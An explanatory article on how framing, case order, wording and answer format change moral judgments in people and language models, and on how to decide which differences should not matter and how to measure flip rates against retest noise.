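# Methods for making elicited moral judgments invariant to presentation

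## How presentation changes moral judgments

A person's answer to a moral question depends partly on how the question is asked. Psychologists have documented for more than forty years that people judge the same act or policy differently when its description changes, when another case comes first, or when they have to pick from a list instead of answering freely. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show the same dependence. This makes moral judgments hard to interpret, since an answer may depend as much on how the question was asked as on the case itself. Researchers have proposed remedies ranging from asking every question in both orders to retraining a model until its answers agree.

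### Kinds of presentation effect

Elicitation is any procedure for getting a moral judgment from a person or a model, including the case description, the question, the answer format and the order of the material. A presentation effect is a change in judgment caused by a change in how the same case is presented. There are four common kinds, though the distinctions between them are not sharp.

Framing effects are the best-known effects of presentation. A framing is a way of describing a case or asking about it. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* describes a study in which some people read that 90 of every 100 lung-cancer patients survive surgery, and others read that 10 die. Radiation therapy, which kills nobody during treatment, was markedly more popular in the second group.

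An order effect is a change in judgment that depends on what came before. In one classic dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello gave people both cases in one order or the other in *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem*. According to *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011), 94% of them accepted diverting the trolley when that case came first, but 78% did when it followed the footbridge case. Acceptance of the push hardly changed (46% when first, 48% when second). Professional philosophers show order effects too, and *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) found the same pattern among 1,023 people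 who ruled on pairs of life-or-death legal cases, with order affecting judgments of one case but not the other.

Wording effects occur when a change of words alters people's judgments, even though the outcomes are still described in the same terms. For example, *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow, 2017) cites the finding that people rate an act such as diverting the trolley as less permissible when the scenario puts them at the switch than when it puts a third party there.

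The kind of answer a question allows can change a model's moral judgment. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four language models read posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of answers when they had to choose a verdict from a fixed list, but in only 9.2% when they saw just the post and gave advice in their own words.

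Whether an effect of presentation is a fault depends on which features of the presentation we have explicitly decided should not affect the judgment. We call these nuisance features. For most purposes, the order of two unrelated cases is an easy candidate. A judgment is invariant if it stays the same when only nuisance features change.

### The disease problem

The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read these options:

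- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.

A second group of 155 read the same story with different options:

- Under programme C, 400 people die.
- Under programme D there is a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 die.

In the first group, 72% chose the certain programme, A. In the second group, 22% chose the certain programme, C, and 78% took the gamble.

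If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so Tversky and Kahneman treat A and C as the same programme described in two ways, and likewise B and D. (Some philosophers and psychologists dispute that the descriptions mean the same.) A person who prefers A to B should then prefer C to D. Each student saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, the drop from 72% choosing A to 22% choosing C means that at least half of the students, give or take about ten percentage points for groups of this size, would have chosen differently if given the other version.

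Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the requirement with an example from eyesight. If one mountain looks taller than its neighbour from the north and shorter from the south, at least one of the views is misleading, because the mountains have not changed. In the later article, they define invariance for choices as the requirement that different representations of the same choice problem yield the same preference. They count two descriptions as the same problem if the decision maker would, on reflection, see them as alternative descriptions of one problem.

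A person can reasonably prefer either the certain programme or the gamble, but that preference shouldn't depend on how the options are described. A failure of invariance therefore shows that something other than the case has influenced the answers, but it doesn't show which answer is better.

They explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost adds less than the one before. Suppose value follows the square root of the number of lives, leaving out the theory's distortion of probabilities. Saving 200 lives for certain is then worth √200, about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, about 8.2, so people prefer the certain programme. In the other version, 400 certain deaths are worth −20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth two-thirds of −24.5,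 about −16.3, so people prefer the gamble. The preference reverses because the reference point is "everyone dies" in the first version and "nobody dies" in the second, which makes the same outcomes gains in one and losses in the other. If each further life counted as much as the one before, the options would tie in both versions.

The effect has replicated unusually well, though the original result looks larger than is typical. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* puts the typical size at about 0.6 standard deviations and cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, where the effect was 0.61 on a closely related scale. The 1981 percentages give about 1.05 on that second scale. In *Online panels in social science research*, 73.7% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose the certain programme in the lives-saved version and 41.0% in the deaths version, a gap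 of about 33 points, compared with 50 in 1981.

### How a language model yields a judgment

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers therefore have to decide what to count as the model's moral judgment, and they derive it from these probabilities in several ways.

One way to measure a model's moral judgment is to read its next-word probabilities directly. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses unfinished sentences such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", adds up the probabilities of 14 approving next words (acceptable, right, good) and subtracts those of 14 disapproving ones. If the approving words totaled 0.05 and the disapproving words 0.45, the score would be −0.40. This gives a graded answer, but the result still depends on the prompt. When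 the sentence stopped at "is", without "morally", a small Llama model put only 2 to 16% of its probability on evaluative words. Adding two introductory sentences raised that to 31 to 63%.

Another way to elicit a judgment is to let the model write its answer. The software draws each next token at random, roughly in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Retest noise is how often the judgment changes when exactly the same question is repeated. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran every unaltered post three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times for 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 for 86.6%. A presentation effect has to change verdicts more often than retest noise does to be meaningful.

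Forced choice limits the answer to a few labels. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), the model reads two situations, numbered 1 and 2, and must reply with only the number of the morally worse one. Each pair appears in both orders because models are known to favor an option based on its position. This format makes answers easy to count but loses information. Suppose a model chooses a situation with probability 0.52 when it is listed first and 0.48 when it is listed second. If the researcher records only the likelier answer, the verdict flips even though the probability has hardly changed. A much larger shift, from 0.95 to 0.60, leaves the recorded verdict unchanged.

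In the Reddit study, surface edits such as removing one sentence or changing the weather produced a flip rate (the share of cases whose verdict changes between two presentations) of 7.5%. That is no more than the models' own inconsistency, which ranged from 4 to 13% depending on the model. Retelling the post from another point of view, or as a plain first-person dilemma without the forum's jargon, produced a flip rate of 24.3%. Two human reviewers checked 100 of the altered texts and judged that all of them kept the core conflict, so changed facts are unlikely to explain the flips.

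Neither figure in the format result, 38.2% against 9.2%, is a natural rate of blame, because the researchers balanced the sample so that each type of verdict was equally common in GPT-4.1's first answers. Another model sorted the free-form advice into verdicts. About a fifth of the replies to unaltered posts contained no verdict, so some of the drop comes from models declining to judge rather than judging more kindly. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. *Do large language models rank moral values?* treats the question of whether models are more sensitive than people as unsettled.

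Developers and users both have practical reasons to want stable judgments. A developer usually tests a model with one prompt in one format and reports the result as a fact about the model. If another format would have produced different verdicts, the test is a poor guide to how the model will behave in the product, where users write as they please and the model doesn't have to choose from a list. A user who asks whether they treated their sister badly wants an answer about what they did, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva raise the concern that outcomes will come to depend on how skilfully a person tells the story. New facts about the sister should still change the verdict.

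### Three ways a gap can close

In an invented case, a river is rising and a town council can open a floodgate that keeps one district dry but floods a smaller one. A model judges 100 versions of this decision, with different numbers of homes. It approves of opening the gate in 70 versions when the text states how many homes stay dry, but in only 30 when the text states how many are flooded. A reader can work out the missing number from either text. After someone applies a remedy, the model approves in 70% of versions under both framings.

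This could be removal, meaning that the nuisance feature no longer influences the judgment. In that case, the model approves of 70 versions based on the homes and the people in them. Removal could equally have led to 30% or 55% approval, and there is no special reason to think the midpoint of the two old figures is right.

The gap in approval between the two framings may close even though the framing still influences the model's judgments. The simplest way this can happen is that opposite effects cancel out. Suppose the model approves of 40 versions under both framings, 30 others only when it reads about dry homes, and the last 30 only when it reads about flooded ones. Approval is 70% under each framing, yet 60 of the 100 verdicts depend on the framing. Before the remedy, as few as 40 might have, so the flip rate could rise even as the gap vanished. The influence can also shift to responses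 the test doesn't measure. The model's yes-or-no verdicts might agree in all 100 versions while its open-ended advice still encourages the council to go ahead under one framing and warns against it under the other.

Invariance could also come from imposition, where one framing's answer is used everywhere. For example, a remedy might rewrite every text in terms of homes kept dry before the model judges it. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people would satisfy invariance this way if they coded all outcomes in one dominant frame, such as survival. In the disease problem, about 72% of people would presumably choose the certain programme in both versions if every outcome were coded as lives saved, compared with about 22% if every outcome were coded as deaths, so the two policies would both be invariant but favour opposite programmes.

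The closed gap is therefore consistent with all three results. Comparing verdicts version by version would expose cancellation, and asking for free-form advice might expose influence that had moved elsewhere. Neither check can distinguish removal from imposition, because both produce the same answer under each framing. Under imposition, however, that answer depends on the standard the remedy's designer chose. If the designer had chosen flooded homes, approval would have settled at 30%.

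A more basic doubt is whether people always have an underlying moral judgment that would remain once the effects of presentation were removed. *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, quotes Kahneman's later view that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance".

If he is right, there may be no judgment about the floodgate case that is independent of framing, and a remedy could produce a stable answer only by imposing one. According to the notes, the evidence doesn't settle whether he is right.

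Real remedies can produce mixed results. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) examined a model before and after further training on moral arguments that the model itself had scored. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of verdicts before the training and 6.6% after it. But the share of replies that accepted the user's own framing of a problem rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. Grades from a second model on the same replies also showed a rise, of 4.3 percentage points. The two graders flagged such replies at very different rates, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

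## Deciding which differences should not matter

Choosing which features to treat as nuisances requires a moral judgment. *Reliable but not home free?* (Andow, 2016) defines framing effects on moral intuitions as sensitivity to morally irrelevant differences, so anyone who calls something a framing effect has already judged the difference morally irrelevant. It is better to make that judgment openly, for one difference at a time, before measuring anything.

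### Listing the differences

The work starts with a list of everything that varies between presentations. In the floodgate case, where a council can keep one district dry by flooding a smaller one, a researcher could vary:

- the order of the options or cases, and the letters that label the options
- whether the text gives the number of homes that stay dry or the number that flood
- whether the question is if the council should open the gate or if it should not
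- whether the flood follows from opening the gate or from leaving it alone
- whether the person deciding is "you" or somebody else
- whether the official responsible defends the decision in the text
- whether the smaller district contains a hospital

The option letters should not matter on any moral theory, whereas the hospital changes the case itself. Most other differences, including case order, are harder to classify. Order should not matter once everyone has read both cases and had a chance to revise their answers. People accept diverting the trolley less often after reading the footbridge case, and someone could defend them by saying that the footbridge case made them notice a reason they had missed. But people who read the cases in the opposite order can consider the same reason when they revise.

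It is sensible to start by treating letters and order as nuisance features, the hospital as a morally relevant change, and everything else as disputed until someone has checked it.

### Whether two descriptions mean the same

Tversky and Kahneman's claim that programmes A and C are the same depends on subtraction. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, points out that the subtraction works only if readers take "200" to mean exactly 200. They often don't, because in ordinary English someone with twenty-five pounds can truthfully say "I have twenty pounds".

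Mandel gave people a version of the disease problem about 600 people in a war-torn region, then asked how they had understood the number in the certain option. Of the respondents, 64% read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". For the majority, the certain option meant that 200 or more people would be saved in one version and that 400 or more would die in the other. These are different outcomes, so it can be sensible to choose the first and avoid the second. Mandel found a framing effect only among people who read the number as a minimum. When he stated both parts of the outcome (200 saved and 400 not saved), the "at least" readings fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared.

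Later evidence suggests that he explained part of the effect. Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, describe another of his experiments, in which he added the word "exactly" to the options. The gap between the two versions fell from 32 points to 16, but he had only about 38 people in each group and the reduction was not statistically significant. They repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" in place. (Mandel published a reply.)

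Complete descriptions don't reliably remove framing effects. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports that, across 81 variants of the risky-choice problem, the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options mention the good part of the outcome, the bad part or both. In a follow-up with 1,697 people, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, the 477 who chose between fully described options still showed a framing effect. A careful rewrite should therefore shrink a gap that comes from unequal descriptions, and whatever gap remains is more likely to reflect bias.

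Mandel also found that the surrounding text can change how people read a number. When the story explained that only 200 vaccines were available, 71% of readers took "200 will be saved" to mean at most 200. Two sentences that mean the same thing in isolation may therefore differ in meaning within a particular case, so a researcher has to check the full text that the judge will see.

### What a reader can infer from the wording

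Two logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) proposes a stricter standard, information equivalence, which holds when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of frame.

The standard illustration is a cup filled to the halfway line. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, review experiments in which speakers were more likely to call the cup "half empty" if it had previously been full. Listeners infer this history from the wording. When an experimenter had people pour water from a full cup into an empty one and then asked for "a half-empty cup", they tended to hand over the one that had started full.

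A speaker's choice of frame can also reveal what they think. People who had to describe a research team's record were more likely to report the number of successes if they knew the team was strong. A manager who hears that 30 of 50 projects succeeded, rather than that 20 failed, therefore has some reason to think better of the team. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same explanation for why "75% lean" beef gets better ratings than "25% fat" beef. Listeners who hear "75% lean" infer that ordinary beef is less lean, while those who hear "25% fat" infer that it is less fatty.

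An experiment on basketball suggests that when such leaks lead readers to guess a missing fact from the wording, researchers can deal with them by supplying the fact. People rated a player as more valuable when they read that he "made 40% of shots" than when they read that he "missed 60%". The effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew what a typical player scores. The same people showed the usual effect on a medical question, so they weren't immune to framing in general.

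For the floodgate, this means telling readers how many homes such floods usually reach. An official who says that opening the gate "keeps 600 homes dry" may also be revealing that she wants it opened. Her preference is information too, but a judge who is meant to reach an independent verdict has good reason to set it aside. So leaked information can explain why a judgment changed without justifying the change.

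Leakage also doesn't yet explain the disease problem. Each version describes both programmes in the same frame, so someone would have to show why hearing "saved" twice should favour the certain programme over the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has shown this.

### "Should" and "should not"

A polarity pair is two questions about one act, one asking whether it should be done and the other whether it should not be done. The pair is an imperfect consistency test because a judge can coherently answer no to both questions, although a judge who answers yes to one should answer no to the other.

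Suppose a woman is considering giving a kidney to a stranger, and "should" means "is morally required to". Many people think she may either donate the kidney or keep it, so they will reject both "she should donate" and "she should not donate". These statements are contraries, meaning that they can't both be true but can both be false. The contradictory of "she should donate", which is true exactly when that statement is false, is "it is not the case that she should donate".

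| Judge's view of the act | "She should do it" | "She should not do it" |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Accept | Reject |
| Forbidden | Reject | Accept |
| Permitted but not required | Reject | Reject |
| No coherent view | Accept | Accept |

(Some philosophers believe in dilemmas where a person is bound to do two incompatible things, and they would dispute the last row. On the usual reading, where "should" gives the verdict after weighing everything, it stands.)

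A scorer who overlooks the third row will find contradictions that aren't there. If a coherent judge considers 100 acts and thinks 30 of them are merely permitted, the scorer records 30 failures. Averaging the two answers makes a judge who is certain look undecided. For an act that is merely permitted, the judge gives 0% support to "should" and 0% to "should not". The scorer reverses the second figure to 100%, so the average is 50%.

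A judge who rejects both "the act is required" and "the act is forbidden" may coherently believe that the act is optional, or may just have a habit of answering no. We can tell these apart by also asking whether it is permissible to do the act and whether it is permissible not to. A judge who thinks the act is optional will say yes to both questions, while one who always says no will reject both.

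The simplest fix is to use statements that really are contradictories. Andow quotes a question from one study about whether it is "morally permissible to redirect the trolley" and a question from another about whether Karl "shouldn't, in terms of morality" do such a thing. Agreeing with one commits a person to disagreeing with the other, provided both are about the same act and "shouldn't" means the act is forbidden.

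### Acts, omissions and who is speaking

Suppose the floodgate is already open, and the smaller district will flood unless the council closes it. If the council does nothing, the same homes flood as before. If only outcomes matter, the difference between opening the gate and leaving it open is a nuisance feature. But many people, including many moral philosophers, think doing harm is worse than allowing it, so they would blame the council more for opening the gate. Psychologists call a preference for harmful inaction over less harmful action "omission bias", a term that assumes only outcomes matter. An experiment can measure how much the distinction affects people's judgments, but not whether it should.

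Some differences are only verbal. "The doctor withdrew treatment" and "the doctor stopped giving treatment" can describe the same event, so a researcher who changes the verb while keeping the event fixed has a good candidate for a nuisance feature, one that should not affect the judgment. Changing who or what causes a flood is more than a verbal difference because it changes the event itself.

If it is permissible for John to divert the trolley, it should be permissible for you in the same position, but readers may not picture the same position. Andow reports a study in which people rated how much control the person at the switch had over the outcome, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.28 when the person was "you" and 5.12 when it was "John". If people believe they would have less control than John, changing the grammatical person also changes the facts of the case as they understand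 it.

In two experiments published in 2017, with about 200 people each, Andow tested whether "you" affects more basic judgments about whether the bystander's death counts against acting and whether the five lives saved count in favour. He found no effect. This suggests, tentatively, that the pronoun changes how people weigh the reasons or imagine the scene, but not what they count as a reason. However, about a quarter of people in the first experiment didn't agree that the death counted against acting, so some may not have understood the statements as he intended. With a language model, "you" could also refer to the AI system, and whether an AI system should divert a trolley is a different question from whether a bystander should.

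Narrators in the Reddit posts about quarrels often defend themselves, mixing factual claims with tone. A claim such as "She had agreed to it the week before" ought to matter if it is true, while a confident or wounded tone is closer to pure presentation. Deleting the whole defence would remove facts, but keeping it favours people who are good at defending themselves. A researcher can hold every factual claim fixed and vary only the tone, but tone can also convey remorse, which might bear on how much blame someone deserves. Much of the disagreement here is about evidence, specifically how far a judge should believe one side of a quarrel.

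### Whether it can be rational to answer differently

So far the defence of the person who changes their answer has been that the two versions differ in some way. A more radical defence is that changing the answer can be rational even when the versions are equivalent.

McKenzie and colleagues argue that the demand for invariance assumes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Real values are rarely that precise. Suppose a council member gives safety between two and three times the weight of fairness, and compares a plan that scores 5 on both with one that scores 4 on safety and 6 on fairness. She should prefer the first plan, because its extra point of safety is worth between 2 and 3 points of fairness and it scores only 1 point lower on fairness. If the second plan scored 7.5 on fairness instead, the first would be 2.5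 points lower, and which plan was better would depend on an exact weight that she doesn't have. If one framing then led her to choose the first plan and another led her to choose the second, neither choice would go against her values.

Values can also conflict. Sartre described a student torn between leaving France to fight the Nazis and staying to look after his mother. He should go if he thinks of himself as a citizen, but stay if he thinks of himself as a son. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez holds that a rational person facing such a conflict needs to be able to look at it from each side, and that some framing effects may come from this ability. In *Against extensionality*, part of a 2022 article, he says that we need to rethink the assumption that reasoning based on frames is irrational, though he defends only some framing effects. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and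 morally valid reasons*, argues that more framing effects may be rational than Bermúdez allows, possibly including those in many of the standard experiments.

Critics reply that the people in Bermúdez's examples know both descriptions fit the same outcome, so they have no excuse for preferring it under only one of them. Another reply is that if the frames do bring in different reasons, we can write those reasons into the options and keep invariance for the options described this way.

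Bermúdez's argument seems to justify ordinary framing effects less than it first appears to, because it concerns someone who has looked at a problem from several sides and remains torn. The students in the disease experiment each saw one version, and a language model under test usually sees one prompt, so neither has considered the alternatives. McKenzie and colleagues note that Bermúdez himself doesn't explain simple risky-choice effects this way. His argument does, however, count against a remedy that teaches a judge to see every case from one side only.

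Kahneman and Tversky leave it to the decision maker to judge, on reflection, which differences should matter. They reported that people who had contradicted themselves were puzzled and wanted to be consistent, but gave no figures. In two experiments from 1993, 69% and 47% of the people who showed the framing effect on the disease problem said that both versions should be treated alike. In a similar test by McKenzie and colleagues, about 20% of people changed their choice between versions. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), those people rated the change 1.3 on average, while people who hadn't changed rated it 0.1. Arguments for and against invariance had little effect on either group. But people who have just given two different answers have a motive to defend them, so it would be better to ask people who have no answers of their own to defend.

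There can be reasons to want invariance even if no single answer is irrational. If two users bring the same quarrel to the same model and it blames one of them because of a turn of phrase, that user has a fair complaint. Choices that are harmless one at a time can also combine badly. Kahneman and Tversky constructed a pair of gambling problems in which the typical answers together gave people a worse gamble than the opposite answers would have.

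### When added context moves the judgment

In some cases a researcher who demanded invariance would be asking for the wrong thing. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 language models on 302 dilemmas, in each of which one of two actions breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They then made up to three changes to each dilemma:

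- Consequentialist: killing the leader "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang".
- Emotional: the hostages' screams and pleas for help can be heard on a recording.
- Relational: the hostages are your family.

For each change, they subtracted the probability that a model breaks the rule in the original from the probability that it breaks it in the altered version. They asked every question ten times in each combination of three formats and two option orders, then averaged the 60 answers. In effect, they treated format and order as nuisance features and the added context as something that might matter.

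Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas moved about as much as the others. In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people moved in the same direction, by 12.2 points for the relational change, 10.5 for the emotional one and 8.3 for the consequentialist one. But the models, on average, responded most to the consequentialist change. One small model agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, yet its shifts on the consequentialist and emotional changes correlated fairly well with theirs (0.52 and 0.61).

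Sauter and Schirmer say that each change preserves the underlying physical consequences, but the hostage example fits that description less well. The original scenario never mentioned the benefit of preventing further crimes, so a judge who gives it some weight is responding to a new fact. Whether it matters that the hostages are your family is an old dispute about partiality. The screams are the closest to pure presentation, since anyone could guess that hostages are terrified, though screams might also be evidence of how urgent the danger is. A model trained to give one answer across all of these versions would have learned to ignore differences that many people think should matter.

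People also respond to things they shouldn't, so human agreement can't settle which differences should matter. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how much sensitivity is desirable, and suggest that a legal system might want less of it than a personal assistant. They also acknowledge that they didn't test morally irrelevant changes. This omission matters most for the consequentialist and emotional versions, which are about ten words longer than the originals on average. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would have shown how much of the shift came from the extra text alone. The relational versions are hardly longer than the originals, so length can't explain much of their shift.

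### A sorting procedure

A researcher can turn all this into a routine, and should complete it before seeing how the judge responds. Otherwise the researcher may be tempted to call a difference irrelevant because the judge's sensitivity to it is embarrassing.

1. **State the equivalence claim** as a sentence that could turn out false. For the floodgate: "'600 of the 1,000 homes will stay dry' and '400 of the 1,000 homes will flood' describe the same outcome, and neither gives a reader information about the decision that the other lacks." For a polarity pair, say whether "should" means required or merely advisable, and which combinations of answers count as inconsistent.
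2. **Check how people read each version.** Give each one to separate readers who play no other part in the study. Ask whether at least, exactly or at most 400 homes will flood, whether that is a lot for such a flood, and whether the writer seems to favour opening the gate. If the two groups answer differently, rewrite the texts and try again. Two reviewers may catch a changed fact, but it takes dozens of readers to find out how common an "at least" reading is.
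3. **Ask whether the difference could matter.** Show both versions to new readers who haven't judged the case, and ask whether anything in the difference could justify a different verdict, and why. Their reasons are worth more than their votes, since a majority can be wrong about morality. A serious reason on each side makes the feature disputed.
4. **Treat the three groups differently.** Nuisance features can go into averages and training. Morally relevant changes become relevance controls, which check that the judge still responds to the facts. Disputed features stay out of both the averaging and the training, and the researcher reports the results for each version separately.

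The last rule matters because averaging over a disputed feature implicitly assumes that the feature doesn't matter. Suppose a judge approves of flooding the smaller district in 30% of cases when the council opens the gate and in 70% when it leaves the gate alone. The average is 50%, and someone who thinks the difference between doing and allowing harm matters will consider that wrong for both versions. Training a model to answer both versions alike goes further, because it teaches the model that the difference doesn't matter.

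## Measuring how much a judgment depends on presentation

Once a researcher has decided that the wording of the floodgate case should not affect the verdict, the next step is to measure how much it does. A judge who gives different verdicts on two wordings may be reacting to the wording, or may be so undecided that they would also have changed their verdict if shown the first wording again. To tell these apart, the researcher has to start by asking exactly the same question twice.

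### Retest noise

People change their moral verdicts surprisingly often even when the question stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, an agent could sacrifice one person to save five, and people rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it. The second round kept the dilemmas in the same order and changed only the characters' names, to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

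In the footbridge case, 10% of people crossed the scale's midpoint between their first and second ratings. In two of the other cases, 16% and 20% did. Including people who moved onto or off the midpoint raises the three figures to about 22%, 27% and 35%, so a researcher has to define a changed verdict before reporting how many people changed theirs. Psychologists usually report the correlation between the two ratings instead, which averaged 0.66. That is close to the 0.70 that many of them treat as adequate, but it doesn't show how many people changed sides.

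Some of these people might have thought about the case during the week and changed their minds for a good reason, and those changes would not be noise. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that such reasons could not easily explain the changes.

Retest noise is a particular problem for surveys that collect moral preferences to build into an AI system. Boerstler and colleagues point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, a study of how people allocate scarce kidneys, that such surveys almost always question each person only once. If someone gives the kidney to patient A rather than patient B, we can't tell from one answer whether they would choose A nine times out of ten or only six.

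With a language model, retest noise depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At temperature zero the model gives its most likely answer nearly every time, so the noise almost disappears, but the underlying judgment may be no firmer. If a model has a 55% chance of approving opening the gate under one wording and a 45% chance under another, at temperature zero it will always approve under the first and never under the second. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, compared seven models at temperature 0.7 and at zero, and found that measured sensitivity to framing was higher at zero, though they trust the direction of this result more than its size. It makes sense to test a model at the temperature its users will get, and to ask each question many times.

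### Flip rate

The flip rate between two wordings includes retest noise, so it is tempting to subtract the noise and report what is left. This is a mistake, at least until both figures are on the page. Suppose a model approves of opening the gate with probability p under one wording and q under the other, and each answer is an independent draw. Then:

- two answers to the first wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p)
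- two answers to the second wording differ with probability 2q(1 − q)
- one answer to each wording differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives exactly (p − q)², the square of the shift in probability, which makes moderate shifts look tiny. If approval falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the flip rate is 52% and the noise is 48%, so the difference is only 4 points even though the probability of approval has moved by 20 points.

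The noise figure also has to come from the same kind of comparison as the flip rate. This affects how to interpret the largest study of moral flip rates in models, by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. They had a model write eleven altered versions of each of 2,939 Reddit posts about quarrels, then collected about 129,000 verdicts on the altered posts from four other models. Their persuasion cues are single sentences such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

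| Model | Retest noise | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

They conclude that surface edits do little more than repetition would. The table supports this less clearly than the overall figures do, because GPT-4.1 flipped almost twice as often after a surface edit as its noise figure would predict. The noise figure also overstates how many flips repetition alone would produce. It is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas a flip is a disagreement between one new verdict and the majority of those three runs. For a model that wavers between two verdicts, repetition alone would produce only a third to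 two-thirds as many flips as the noise figure implies, or roughly 3 to 5.5% across the four models. So surface edits probably do have a small effect. Some of that effect may be legitimate, since one of the "non-essential" sentences removed gave the narrator's height and weight in a post about body image.

The effect of point of view is well above the noise by any measure. Retelling the post in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and retelling it as a plain first-person dilemma flipped 21.3%. However, the retold posts came with their own instructions and verdict labels ("at fault" instead of the forum's slang), so the labels may have caused some of these flips.

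Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also asked the models about 200 unaltered posts fifteen times each, and found that the posts with the most varied answers flipped most often when altered. Ambiguous cases would flip often even without alterations, though they take this pattern as a sign that small changes tip such cases one way or the other. Where the variation corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35 between two verdicts, their fitted curves predict flips in 35 to 55% of comparisons, and repeating the question would produce about 45%. The results are more worrying for posts on which the models were almost unanimous, where the curves predict flips in 15 to 25% of comparisons, against about 3% from repetition.

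### Direction as well as size

A flip rate measures how many verdicts changed but not in which direction. Let b be the share of cases that a judge approves only under the first wording, and c the share approved only under the second. The flip rate is b + c, and the change in average approval is b − c. When b and c are equal, as in the floodgate example where opposite effects cancelled, average approval doesn't change. Reporting both figures lets readers work out b and c.

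The persuasion cues show why this matters. Three of them were meant to push blame towards the narrator, and among the flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame, 1,931 went the intended way and 601 went the other way. One cue had the opposite of its intended effect. When the narrator added a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", verdicts blaming the narrator alone rose by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Replacing his closing question about whether he was wrong with that assertion moved three of the four models from blaming nobody to blaming him. If a researcher averaged this cue with one that did help narrators, the two would partly cancel. (Whether such cues are nuisance features at all is disputed, since a line like "They've done this kind of thing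 before" adds a factual claim.)

Shifts can also cancel when a researcher pools different judges. Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each with a proposal the model had to agree or disagree with. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and could easily rob a store. The proposal took one of four forms:

- he should rob the store
- he should not rob the store
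- he should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store
- he should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store

The first two are a polarity pair. The last two also introduce the daughter and a condition, so a difference between them and the first two can't be attributed to the word "not" alone. Elkins and Chun collected 30 answers per model for each version of each dilemma, and counted disagreement with a "should not" proposal as endorsement of the act.

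Another of their dilemmas concerns a soldier ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. Adding "not" to the proposal raised endorsement of firing from 50% to 88% among commercial models from the United States, and lowered it from 48% to 25% among models of Chinese origin. The average of the two groups, weighted equally, rises from 49% to 56.5%, a smaller change than in either group and in the opposite direction from the change among the Chinese models.

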